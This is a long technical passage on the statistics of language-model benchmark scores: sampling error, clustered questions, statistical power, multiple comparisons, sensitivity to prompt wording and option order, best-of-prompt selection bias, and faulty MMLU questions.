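Whether data noise matters depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been on such a test. For benchmark accuracy, prediction noise is the only source of error. If repeated runs always give the same answers, a one-question lead on MMLU is a real difference in benchmark accuracy but almost no evidence of a difference in generalized accuracy.

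Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual relative of MMLU. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares three ways of calculating the error on GPQA Diamond. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, as in the formula above. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but a much too wide one for benchmark accuracy, because it includes data noise that doesn't apply there. Because benchmark accuracy excludes that noise, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

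The second method runs the models several times on each question, which narrows the interval for generalized accuracy. The third narrows it further by fitting a statistical model that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. It depends on more assumptions, such as those about how difficulty varies across questions, but a tester can check some of these against the data.

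The fitted model also separates inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. A group of the language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, they were more consistent when answering the same question repeatedly, but their performance varied more between questions. More runs would therefore help more to steady the scores on the logic task, and more questions would help more on the table task.

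A company that says its model "scores 92% on MMLU" is reporting benchmark accuracy. If it says the model knows more than its rival, it is making a claim about generalized accuracy and has to use the larger sampling error. Most claims based on MMLU scores are of the second kind, since few people care about these 14,079 questions for their own sake.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or the same problem in ten languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong, so the group provides less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to calculate standard errors that allow for this. The corrected error was about 3.1 times the simple one on DROP, a reading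 test with many questions per passage, 1.9 times on the multilingual mathematics test MGSM, and 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

If every group has *m* questions and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, called the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on GSM-Symbolic, which has many variants of each of its templates for school mathematics problems. Qiu had a small open model answer the problems and then repeatedly drew samples of 100. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the sample had ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval did not widen to match, and it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

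With a correlation of 0.74 within templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the standard error should be 2.8 times as large. The measured ratio was about 3.5. Qiu traces the discrepancy to the samples from 100 templates, which included much of a small pool and so varied less than the formula assumes.

Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. The number rose to 6 when Kotawala grouped the questions by subject, of which there are 14. A subject has about 860 questions on average, so even a correlation of 0.001 between questions in the same subject would nearly double the variance.

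The need for this correction depends on whether a new version of the test might have different subjects. In another of Qiu's experiments, the groups were combinations of subject and difficulty in MATH-500. The usual intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when each sample drew on a different selection of groups, but 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix. Kotawala's lower count is therefore better for a claim about new questions in MMLU-Pro's own 14 subjects. The higher count applies to claims about academic knowledge in general, where those subjects are a sample of a larger set.

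### How many questions a test needs

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it will find a significant difference when there is a true difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. At the 5% significance level, the number of questions required is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*/*d*²,

where *d* is the true difference and *v* is the variance of the difference between the two systems' results on a single question. By Wang's rule, *v* is about *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy. Detecting a three-point difference then takes 7.85 × 0.09/0.0009, or about 780 questions. Miller's worked example assumes a slightly larger variance and arrives at 969. Detecting a one-point difference takes nine times as many questions as a three-point one, or about 7,100 at 90% accuracy.

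GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is too small to reliably detect a difference of a few points. If one model is truly three points better than another at around 90% accuracy, a paired test with one answer per question will find a significant difference only about 29% of the time. When it does, it will exaggerate the difference, because only observed gaps of about 4.2 points or more are significant. More answers per question help here too. Miller calculates that the smallest difference a 198-question test can detect with 80% power is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten, assuming questions that range evenly from impossible to trivial.

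The formula requires the variance of the difference, and it is easy to use the wrong variance. Kotawala considers two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, and finds that 1,028 questions are required. Two popular power calculators and a standard textbook formula give 736 for each model in an unpaired test. A user who then multiplies by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gets 515, half the number needed.

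For the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, Kotawala also counts a gap as resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, which requires a *z* of at least 2.8. This is stricter than a significance test at the 5% level, so some of the unresolved gaps would still pass such a test. The result might well change on new questions, though. If the true difference equals the observed one and *z* is exactly 1.96, a repeat test has only a 50% chance of being significant.

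A non-significant difference may only mean that the test was too small. Claiming that two systems perform equally well requires showing that their difference lies within a chosen margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether models keep their accuracy after compression, estimates how many questions are needed to show that two versions are within two points of each other. Assuming no true difference, it takes 2,164 questions for MMLU and 749 for GPQA. MMLU needs more because the two versions disagreed on more of its questions, although GPQA is the harder test. Even the smaller number is nearly four times the size of GPQA Diamond, so a claim that a cheaper model "matches" another on that benchmark is hard to support with one run of each.

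### Many comparisons at once

A 5% chance of a false alarm applies to one comparison. Comparing every pair in a table of models takes many tests, which raises the chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, which make six pairs, on 400 shared questions. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Holm's method applies the full correction to the strongest result and progressively weaker corrections to the rest, so it finds more real differences with the same protection against false positives. With 36 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold for *z* rises from 1.96 to about 3.2. At 90% accuracy, the smallest significant paired difference rises from 0.5 to 0.8 points on MMLU and from 4.2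 to 6.8 points on GPQA Diamond.

These corrections change the results of real comparisons. Mandujano Reyes tested six models on MMLU-Pro, and five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction but only three did afterwards. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, examined the MMLU scores of nine models in a table that Meta published with Llama 3. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant without correction, but not after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. They were the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o and two others of 1.0 and 1.3 points. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use the unpaired test. A paired test might have found some of these gaps significant.

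The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the researchers made, including those left out of the paper. It also applies when a researcher tries many prompts and reports the best. A company that plans and makes only one comparison, between its new model and its previous one, needs no correction.

On a large benchmark, even a corrected test can detect differences too small to matter. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) therefore ranks one model above another only if the data show that it is better by more than two points. That two-point margin is a judgement about what matters in practice and cannot be derived from a statistical test.

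### When the simple formulas fail

The standard error formula relies on an approximation that works well for thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the intervals were less reliable on smaller benchmarks. They don't name a size above which the formula is safe, because that depends on the case.

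The formula is least reliable for very high and very low scores. If a model answers everything correctly, its standard error is zero, as if there were no uncertainty. On GPQA Diamond, a model with 195, 196 or 197 correct answers has an interval that extends above 100%. These cases are becoming relevant as scores rise.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single score. It contains the true accuracies that would make the observed score unsurprising, so it stays between 0% and 100%, and standard software can calculate it. For GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, treated as a single run, the simple formula gives 93.7% to 98.9%. The Wilson interval is 92.7% to 98.2%, which allows for a lower true accuracy.

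For McNemar's test, the number of disagreements matters more than the number of questions. Chandrahas's software switches from the *z* formula to exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. Suppose two models disagree on 14 GPQA Diamond questions and one of them wins 11 of the 14, which puts it four points ahead. The *z* formula gives 2.1, or a probability of about 3% that chance would produce a result this lopsided. The exact probability is 5.7%, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. A third version, mid-p, counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 3.5%. Arawjo recommends it for tests of 15 to 100 questions because the exact version tends to be too cautious.

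Researchers disagree about the best interval for a paired difference on a small test. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about both models' accuracies and updates it with the results. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval, a small adjustment to the simple formula, was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to calculate. Both warn against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the test questions. Its intervals are usually too narrow on small tests, and for paired right-or-wrong results, none of the versions Arawjo tried reached 95% coverage even with 100 questions.

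## Measure how far the score moves with wording, answer order and repeated runs

The formulas for sampling error estimate how much a score would change with different questions but the same prompt, so a statistically significant difference can still come from the settings. GPT-4's lead over Gemini Ultra, for example, reversed with a different prompt. Adding questions doesn't help, because it only makes each model's score with that prompt more precise.

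Prompt sensitivity is how far a model's score moves when only the wording or format of the prompt changes. Suppose two models' MMLU scores vary independently across reasonable prompts, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The choice of prompt then adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the variance of the difference between the scores, while paired sampling error adds only 0.25² = 0.06. The standard error rises from 0.25 to 1.44 points, and the smallest significant difference rises from 0.5 to 2.8 points. A two-point lead would be significant for the prompt used in the test but not for reasonable prompts in general.

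### Wording and format

*MMLU-Pro: A More Robust and Challenging Multi-Task Language Understanding Benchmark* measures how much the prompt affects scores by running models with 24 different but reasonable prompts. On MMLU, a model's best and worst scores were usually 4 to 5 points apart, and at most 10.98. On MMLU-Pro, they were usually about 2 points apart, and at most 3.74.

Such ranges widen as testers try more prompts. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap between best and worst is 1.7 standard deviations for three prompts, 3.1 for ten, 3.9 for 24 and 5.0 for 100. The 24-prompt ranges correspond to a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.3 points on MMLU and about 0.5 on MMLU-Pro. The 1-point standard deviation assumed above was therefore realistic for 2024 models on MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, the same calculation with 0.5 points gives a smallest significant difference of 1.5 points.

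Some newer models have steadier scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open reasoning model, compares it with two others using prompts that varied in wording, level of detail, question position and answer format. Nvidia averaged eight runs for each prompt and calculated the standard deviation of those averages, in points.

| Model | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.42 | 0.41 |
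| Qwen3-30B (thinking version) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.91 | 1.46 |

Part of this is prediction noise, which averaging eight runs reduces but does not remove. On a 198-question test at 70% accuracy, if prediction noise makes up half the variance, averages of eight runs would differ by about 0.8 points even if the prompt had no effect. The GPQA figures for the first two models are below that, so they are not evidence of prompt sensitivity. GPT-OSS does seem sensitive to the prompt, which could easily account for a two-point difference between it and another model.

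*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 five-option questions from the Law School Admission Test. One prompt asked for the answer, one described an expert tutor and a method for eliminating options, and one demanded a single letter. Scores for each of the six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, varied by at most 0.8 points across the three prompts. Scores for the two small models varied by 1.3 and 1.5 points. But most of the larger models scored 97% to 99%, which left little room for any prompt to help.

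The effect can be much larger in small models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten open models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. They used four prompts that differed in phrasing, instruction position, task framing and whether they included three worked examples. The gap between a model's best and worst prompt ranged from 1.4 points for Mistral 7B to 26.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a median of about 11. Parameter count did not reliably predict the gap.

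Findings about prompt sensitivity on other tasks may not apply to multiple-choice tests. In the same study, moving the instruction away from the input lowered five models' scores by 6 to 47 points on two short-text classification tasks. On MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same change moved scores by between −6.3 and +4.3 points.

Scoring code can also create an apparent prompt effect. Karmakar and Chatterjee's program looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. Five models averaged 71% to 90% on ARC-Challenge with the four ordinary prompts but 10% to 20% with a prompt that requested written reasoning. Changing the scoring rule recovered most of the loss, and the study left that prompt out of its spreads.

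Scores vary most in studies that change many features of the prompt together. *DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, combined different option labels, separators, option orders, phrasings and numbers of worked examples into more than 6,500 prompts per question. It tested small open models on 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, including the MMLU subjects. One model, OLMo, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, depending on the prompt. That range is a poor guide to normal use, because some of the thousands of combinations will be very odd. Averaging over the other features gives a more useful figure, and by that measure phrasing alone still changed Mistral 7B's score by 8 points. Worked examples narrowed the ranges but left them above 20 points on the datasets the paper highlights.

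Small changes in the overall score can hide large changes on single questions. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per prompt. Replacing "Please" with "I order you to" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction, but these differences balanced out over the full set. Removing the instruction on answer format did lower the overall score.

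### Repeated runs at the same settings

Scores also vary between runs of the same model with the same prompt. At 90% accuracy on GPQA Diamond, if half of the variance is prediction noise, the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best and worst of five runs would then typically be 3.5 points apart, so an apparent three-point gain could come from rerunning alone.

Ku collected five answers to each LSAT question from each model. The six larger models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, while the two small models did so on only 35% and 45%. GPT-5 scored 98.8% in the experiment on prompts and 97.3% in this experiment, counting only the first of its five answers to each question. That 1.5-point gap is several times larger than the 0.2-point gap between its best and worst prompts, although the two experiments may have used different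 sampling settings.

Meincke and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers varied even with the temperature set to zero. When they counted a question as solved only if all 100 answers were right, most combinations of model and prompt did hardly better than random guessing. They therefore argue that the standard of correctness should match the intended use. Average accuracy is enough for someone who will ask each question once, but someone who needs the right answer every time needs the stricter standard.

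To learn whether a prompt matters, a tester should rerun the unchanged prompt as often as the new ones. A score difference between prompts counts as an effect of the wording only if it is larger than the difference between reruns.

### The order and labels of the options

A model that can answer a question correctly should choose the correct option whatever its position. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested this on 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, at temperature zero. They rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position, and counted the questions on which the model's choice changed at least once.

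| Model | Accuracy | Questions with a changed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% |

Accuracy and stability did not always improve together. With a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose by 7.3 points, and the share of questions on which it changed its choice fell by 7.2 points. Llama's accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but its share of changed choices hardly fell. However, Llama's accuracy varied noticeably with the position of the correct option when it answered directly, and this variation nearly disappeared when it reasoned first.

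A model's preference for certain answer positions can shift its benchmark score if the right answers are unevenly distributed. Suppose a model is 10 percentage points more accurate when the right answer is C than when it is another option, and C is the right answer to 30% of a test's questions instead of 25%. The model's score is then about half a point higher than on a balanced test.

Some MMLU questions have answer options that are awkward to shuffle. Hanna and Feng found 78 questions in their sample with options such as "all of the above", which make little sense when listed first. Such an option was the right answer to 41 of these questions, and in 37 of those it was option D. A tester who shuffles MMLU's answer options should keep the original order for these questions or report them separately.

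*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six current language models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, at low reasoning effort. The 1,700 questions, each with 4 to 32 options, came from a test of graduate-level knowledge and a collection of law exams. Each model answered every question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders. The models scored about 56% to 72%, and each model's scores on its best and worst orders differed by only 1.1 to 2.6 points.

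Many individual answers still changed when the testers reversed the options. GPT-6.1-sol changed 170 of its 1,700 answers. Of these, 56 went from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right and 52 from one wrong option to another, so its score rose by six questions, or 0.35 points. GLM-5.3-Flash changed 620 answers, for a net gain of 26 correct answers.

These numbers allow a rough check of whether option order moves the total score by more than chance would. For GPT-6.1-sol, 118 answers changed between right and wrong. If these changes are random, the difference between two orders has a standard deviation of √118, or about 11 questions, which is 0.64 points. The standard deviation for a single order is then 0.45 points, and scores from eight orders would typically span 1.3 points. The ranges of 1.1 to 2.6 points are roughly what random changes would produce, so shuffling the options acts much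 like other prediction noise in a current model's total score.

This is not true of every model and test. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, ran its small multiple-choice test M-ARC once with the options in their original order, twice with them shuffled, and then again with the order unchanged.

| Model | Best minus worst score, shuffled | Best minus worst score, same order |
|---|---|---|
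| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 points | 2 points |

With so few runs on a small test, the gaps for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance, but Grok 4's score seems to depend on answer order. Across the suite, shuffling tended to lower smaller models' scores more than larger models' scores.

Reruns in a fixed order cannot reveal dependence on answer order. Song and colleagues also tested twelve models that assign a probability to each listed option without writing an answer. Given the same order eight times, the models made the same choice every time on 92% to 100% of the questions. When the order changed, 23% to 64% of their initially correct answers became wrong at least once. A developer could truthfully report almost no variation between runs for such a model, even though its score depended on how the options happened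 to be arranged.

Shuffling usually changes both an option's letter and its place in the list. *Prism-1* (2026) separates the two effects for two open models. Changing only the letters altered 9.1% of Gemma 4 12B's answers and 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's. Moving the options while each kept its own letter altered 12.0% and 22.7%, about as many as a full shuffle did. Position therefore seems to matter more than the label. Sorting the options into a fixed order removes the variation, but the choice of order is still arbitrary. Listing them from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7.2% and 8.5% of answers, with no change in accuracy.

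### Estimating the spread over 100 prompts

Directly measuring the spread in a model's scores across 100 prompt templates takes 1.4 million answers on the full MMLU test. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues) presents PromptEval, which estimates that spread from about 28,000 answers, as many as two ordinary runs.

PromptEval treats each MMLU subject separately. An average subject has about 247 questions, so two runs' worth of answers is about 494. PromptEval distributes these evenly, so each template is tested on about five questions and each question is asked with about two templates. Five answers are too few to score a template directly, since the only possible scores would be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on.

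PromptEval therefore fits a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. It gives each template *i* a quality *θ*ᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty *β*ⱼ, and sets the probability of a right answer to

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ))).

If template quality *θ* exceeds question difficulty *β* by 2, the probability of a correct answer is 88%. Raising the template's quality by 0.2 increases it to 90% on that question, and from 50% to 55% on a harder question where *θ* and *β* were equal. Each answer therefore gives information about both the template and the question. Because it has few answers to work from, PromptEval can also turn each template's text into a list of numbers and estimate quality from those, so that answers for one template help estimate the quality of similar ones.

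PromptEval uses these estimates to predict the probability of a correct answer on each question a template didn't receive. The template's estimated score combines these probabilities with its actual results on the questions it did receive. Sorting the 100 estimated scores gives their distribution. The median is the score a typical prompt achieves, the 95th percentile is what a skilled prompt writer might get, and the 5th percentile is what an inexperienced user might get. In tests against the full data, 200 answers per subject were enough to estimate the median accurately, but estimating the extremes took more.

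The results apply only to the templates the tester chose. The method also gives each template one quality value for all questions in a subject, whereas Meincke and colleagues found that the same wording can help on one question and hurt on another. This probably matters less for the total score than for single questions, because the opposing effects mostly cancel out.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates in full on 15 open models. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were about 10 points apart on average. Over all of MMLU the spread was relatively small, because a template that did well in one subject often did poorly in another. If a template's effects in different subjects were unrelated, averaging over 57 subjects would shrink a 10-point range to about 1.3 points. Llama 3 70B had the highest overall score with every template. The templates differed only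 in formatting details such as separators and spaces, which may be why the MMLU-Pro paper reported larger ranges with more varied prompts.

They found no template that was consistently best across models either. This supports the assumption at the start of this section that two models' prompt effects are largely independent. So giving every model the same prompt, as HELM does, removes one source of unfairness but can still favour one model by luck.

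### Small shifts and large changes in rank

Whether a prompt effect matters for a ranking depends on how far apart the models are. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) examined this in *MÖVE* for a benchmark of German public-sector tasks. In this task, which was not multiple-choice, fifteen models summarised EU legal documents using a generic prompt, the benchmark's usual prompt and a more specific one that set out the summary's sections. The overall score averaged three quality measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

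For a typical model, scores with the best and worst prompts were 0.034 apart, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some models still shifted by as many as seven places in the overall ranking, and by as many as ten on BERTScore F1, which measures similarity to a reference summary. Many models in the middle had almost the same score, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model past several others. The strongest and weakest groups remained separate with every prompt.

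Dalerci and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.683 between prompts on the overall score, so about 16% of model pairs changed order. More specific prompts raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.694, but an improvement that all models share does not affect the ranking.

Summarising leaves a model more freedom than choosing a letter, so prompts probably matter more there than on MMLU. But models' scores are also crowded together on multiple-choice benchmarks. In the October 2026 test by Li and colleagues, six recent models' MMLU scores spanned 6.9 points. A one-point shift from the prompt would again be about 14% of the spread, and models with neighbouring scores could easily swap ranks.

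### Reporting the best of several prompts

Prompt sensitivity also tends to inflate results when a researcher tries several prompts and reports the highest score. Even if all the prompts are equally good, some will score higher by chance, and the reported score will include that luck.

Suppose ten prompts have the same true accuracy, and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error SE. The highest of the ten scores will exceed their mean by about 1.54 SE on average, even though no prompt is better than the others.

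In practice the errors are correlated, because all ten prompts face the same questions. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two prompts. Each error then splits into a shared part with variance *r* × SE² and a separate part with variance (1 − *r*) × SE². The shared part raises or lowers all ten scores together, so it cannot affect which one is highest or by how much. The expected lead is therefore

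1.54 × SE × √(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the lead is half as large, 0.77 SE.

On GPQA Diamond, the standard error at 90% accuracy is 2.1 points. Picking the best of ten equally good prompts biases the score upward by 3.3 points if their errors are independent and by 1.6 points (about three questions) if the errors correlate at 0.75. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the bias is 5.4 points with independent errors and 2.7 with correlated ones. The table shows how the bias at 90% accuracy grows with the number of prompts.

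| Prompts tried | Lead in standard errors (independent) | GPQA Diamond, independent | GPQA Diamond, *r* = 0.75 | MMLU, *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 points | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 points | 2.7 points | 0.3 points |

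On the full MMLU test the bias is too small to explain a three-point gain. On GPQA Diamond it can explain most of one.

Some prompts are better than others, so the best score usually reflects both a real advantage and luck. Suppose the true accuracies of ten prompts on GPQA Diamond have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the separate part of the error has a standard deviation of 1.07 points, as it does when *r* is 0.75. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 1.46 points, and the best score is about 2.25 points above the average. On average, only 1.05 points of that lead would persist on new questions.

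In Ku's study, one such lead disappeared on a larger set of questions. On a 77-question LSAT, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. A paper that reported only the best prompt could have claimed a 17-point gain. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, that prompt scored half a point below the plain one. Ku tested eight models with three prompts each, so one significant result among that many comparisons is not surprising.

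Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, because the luck that helped it win on the first set does not carry over to the second. *SEPO* (2026), which describes a method for optimising prompts automatically, repeats its search with three random seeds, runs each selected prompt on questions the search never used, and reports the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation shows how much the result depends on the luck of the search, but not how much it would change with a different set of held-out questions.

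The first set also has to be large enough to find a good prompt. Habba and colleagues compared ways of choosing among their thousands of prompts. Picking the prompt with the highest observed score became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. Choosing each feature separately worked better, for example by picking the labels with the best average across all phrasings and orders, because each average draws on many more answers than a single prompt's score does.

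MMLU is easy to split because 1,829 of its 15,908 questions are outside the test set. GPQA Diamond is harder, because halving its 198 questions would raise the standard error at 90% accuracy from 2.1 to 3.0 points. A researcher could instead choose the prompt on the GPQA questions that are not in Diamond and keep all 198 for the final score. In either case, using the test set to choose among methods would bias the result. Even running five finished methods on it and reporting the best would bias the reported score upward.

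## Check how much room the benchmark has left

Adding three points to a score of 90% is harder than adding three points to a score of 60%, because fewer wrong answers remain to correct, so a gain near the top usually deserves more credit than an equal gain lower down. This stops being true close to the benchmark's ceiling, the highest meaningful score, where a model can improve mainly by matching mistakes in the answer key or by having seen the answers before.

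### Points, errors and log-odds

Suppose one model improves from 60% to 63% on a 1,000-question test and another improves from 90% to 93%. Each gets 30 more questions right, but the first cuts its errors from 400 to 370, a 7.5% reduction, while the second cuts its errors from 100 to 70, a 30% reduction. In general, a gain from *p*₁ to *p*₂ reduces errors by a fraction (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₁).

Log-odds are another way to compare gains at different levels. The log-odds of an accuracy *p* are

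ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one. A score of 60% means 1.5 right answers per wrong one, and the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. At 63% the log-odds are 0.53, so the gain is 0.13 after rounding. The gain from 90% to 93% is 0.39, three times as large. The measure follows from the statistical model behind PromptEval, in which the log-odds of a right answer equal ability minus difficulty. If all the questions on a test were equally hard, a gain in log-odds would be a gain in ability, whatever the starting score.

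| Change in score | Points | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 63% | 3 | 7.5% | 0.13 |
| 90% to 93% | 3 | 30% | 0.39 |
| 96% to 99% | 3 | 75% | 1.42 |
| 43.9% to 86.4% (GPT-3 to GPT-4 on MMLU) | 42.5 | 76% | 2.09 |
| 86.4% to 94.4% (GPT-4 to the best MMLU score of October 2026) | 8 | 59% | 0.98 |

The last two rows show how much the choice of measure matters. MMLU scores rose more than five times as much from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as they have since then in percentage points, but only about twice as much in log-odds.

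Both measures can mislead. Points are a poor guide to how hard a gain was to achieve, but they are the right measure when every error does equal harm, since both models in the first example make 30 fewer mistakes per 1,000 questions. The share of errors removed depends on the direction of the comparison. Going from 90% to 93% removes 30% of the errors, but going from 93% to 90% increases them by 43%. The share can also make a tiny change look impressive. A model that goes from 192 to 194 right answers on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has removed a third of its errors.

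Log-odds mislead when questions differ a lot in difficulty, as they do on MMLU. Suppose two models get 80% of a test entirely right, and on the remaining, harder 20% one scores 50% and the other 65%. Their total scores are 90% and 93%. The gain in log-odds is 0.39 on the whole test but 0.62 on the hard questions, the only ones where the models differ.

Neither the share of errors removed nor log-odds accounts for guessing. On a four-option test, a model that improves from 25% to 28% has gone from pure guessing to answering about 4% of the questions without guessing. Its gain in log-odds is 0.15, close to the gain from 60% to 63%. Both measures also treat 100% as the best possible score, but on most benchmarks the highest achievable score is lower.

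### Faulty questions in MMLU

One MMLU question asks for a biotic factor that could affect a population's growth rate. A biotic factor is a living one, so the right option is a sudden reduction in animal food, but the answer key marks the destruction of the ozone layer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites this as an example of an answer-key error.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) measured how common such faults are. They drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, and 14 experts checked all 5,700 by hand. An expert first judged whether each question and its options were clear. If they were, the expert decided whether one option, several or none was correct, and whether the answer key agreed. The experts checked the answer in the question's original source or, if they couldn't find it, looked for evidence in textbooks,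 government websites and similar sources. The annotated questions are called MMLU-Redux.

The experts found faults in 338 questions, or 5.9%. Weighting each subject by its size raises the estimate for the whole test to 6.49%, or about 910 questions, more than twice the 420 in a three-point gain. Answer-key errors, where the key is wrong or there is no single right answer, make up 3.58% of MMLU. The other 2.91% are questions or options too unclear to answer reliably.

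The experts checked only 100 questions per subject, so sampling error alone makes the 6.49% estimate uncertain by about 0.9 points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from professional law, the largest subject, which has 1,534 questions and accounts for about 30% of the estimated faults. Virology has the highest fault rate but is so small that it accounts for only about 10%.

| Subject | Faulty questions out of 100 | Most common fault |
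|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | Wrong answer in the key (33) |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | Unclear question (14) |
| College chemistry | 25 | Wrong answer in the key (21) |
| Professional law | 18 | Several right answers (11) |
| Human sexuality | 17 | Unclear question (11) |

In nine subjects, including philosophy, prehistory and college physics, the experts found no faults at all.

Many faults arose when the questions were copied from their sources. In college chemistry, some questions ran over several lines, and part of the question ended up as option A while the real option D disappeared. Some econometrics questions refer to a missing equation. The professional law questions are written for US law without saying so. In one formal logic question, one formula is marked correct and an equivalent one is marked wrong, although they differ only by a pair of brackets.

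Experts don't always agree on what counts as a fault. Gema and colleagues had three annotators judge questions from five subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a question was faulty at all, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

### Effects on rankings

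Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions changes how models rank. They compared ten leading models of 2024 on the five worst subjects. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth among the ten to a four-way tie for first. The paper reports a rise from 16th to first, which overstates the change because it compares the model's rank among all the models on HELM's leaderboard with its rank among these ten.

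The new ranks also rest on very few questions. Only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound, and the ten models got between 37 and 40 of them right. The standard error of a score of about 90% on 43 questions is 4.6 points, so the order could easily change with other questions. GPT-4's score in human sexuality reportedly fell from 91% to 43% when only sound questions counted, but removing the faulty questions can't explain that drop. A model that gets 91% of the 131 questions right makes about 12 mistakes, so it must get at least 71 of the 83 sound questions right, or 86%. The two scores must differ in some other way, perhaps in how the replies were scored.

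For most comparisons on the full test, the faults matter less than these examples suggest. If one model is three points better than another on the sound questions and the two do equally well on the faulty ones, the gap on the whole test is 0.935 × 3, or 2.8 points.

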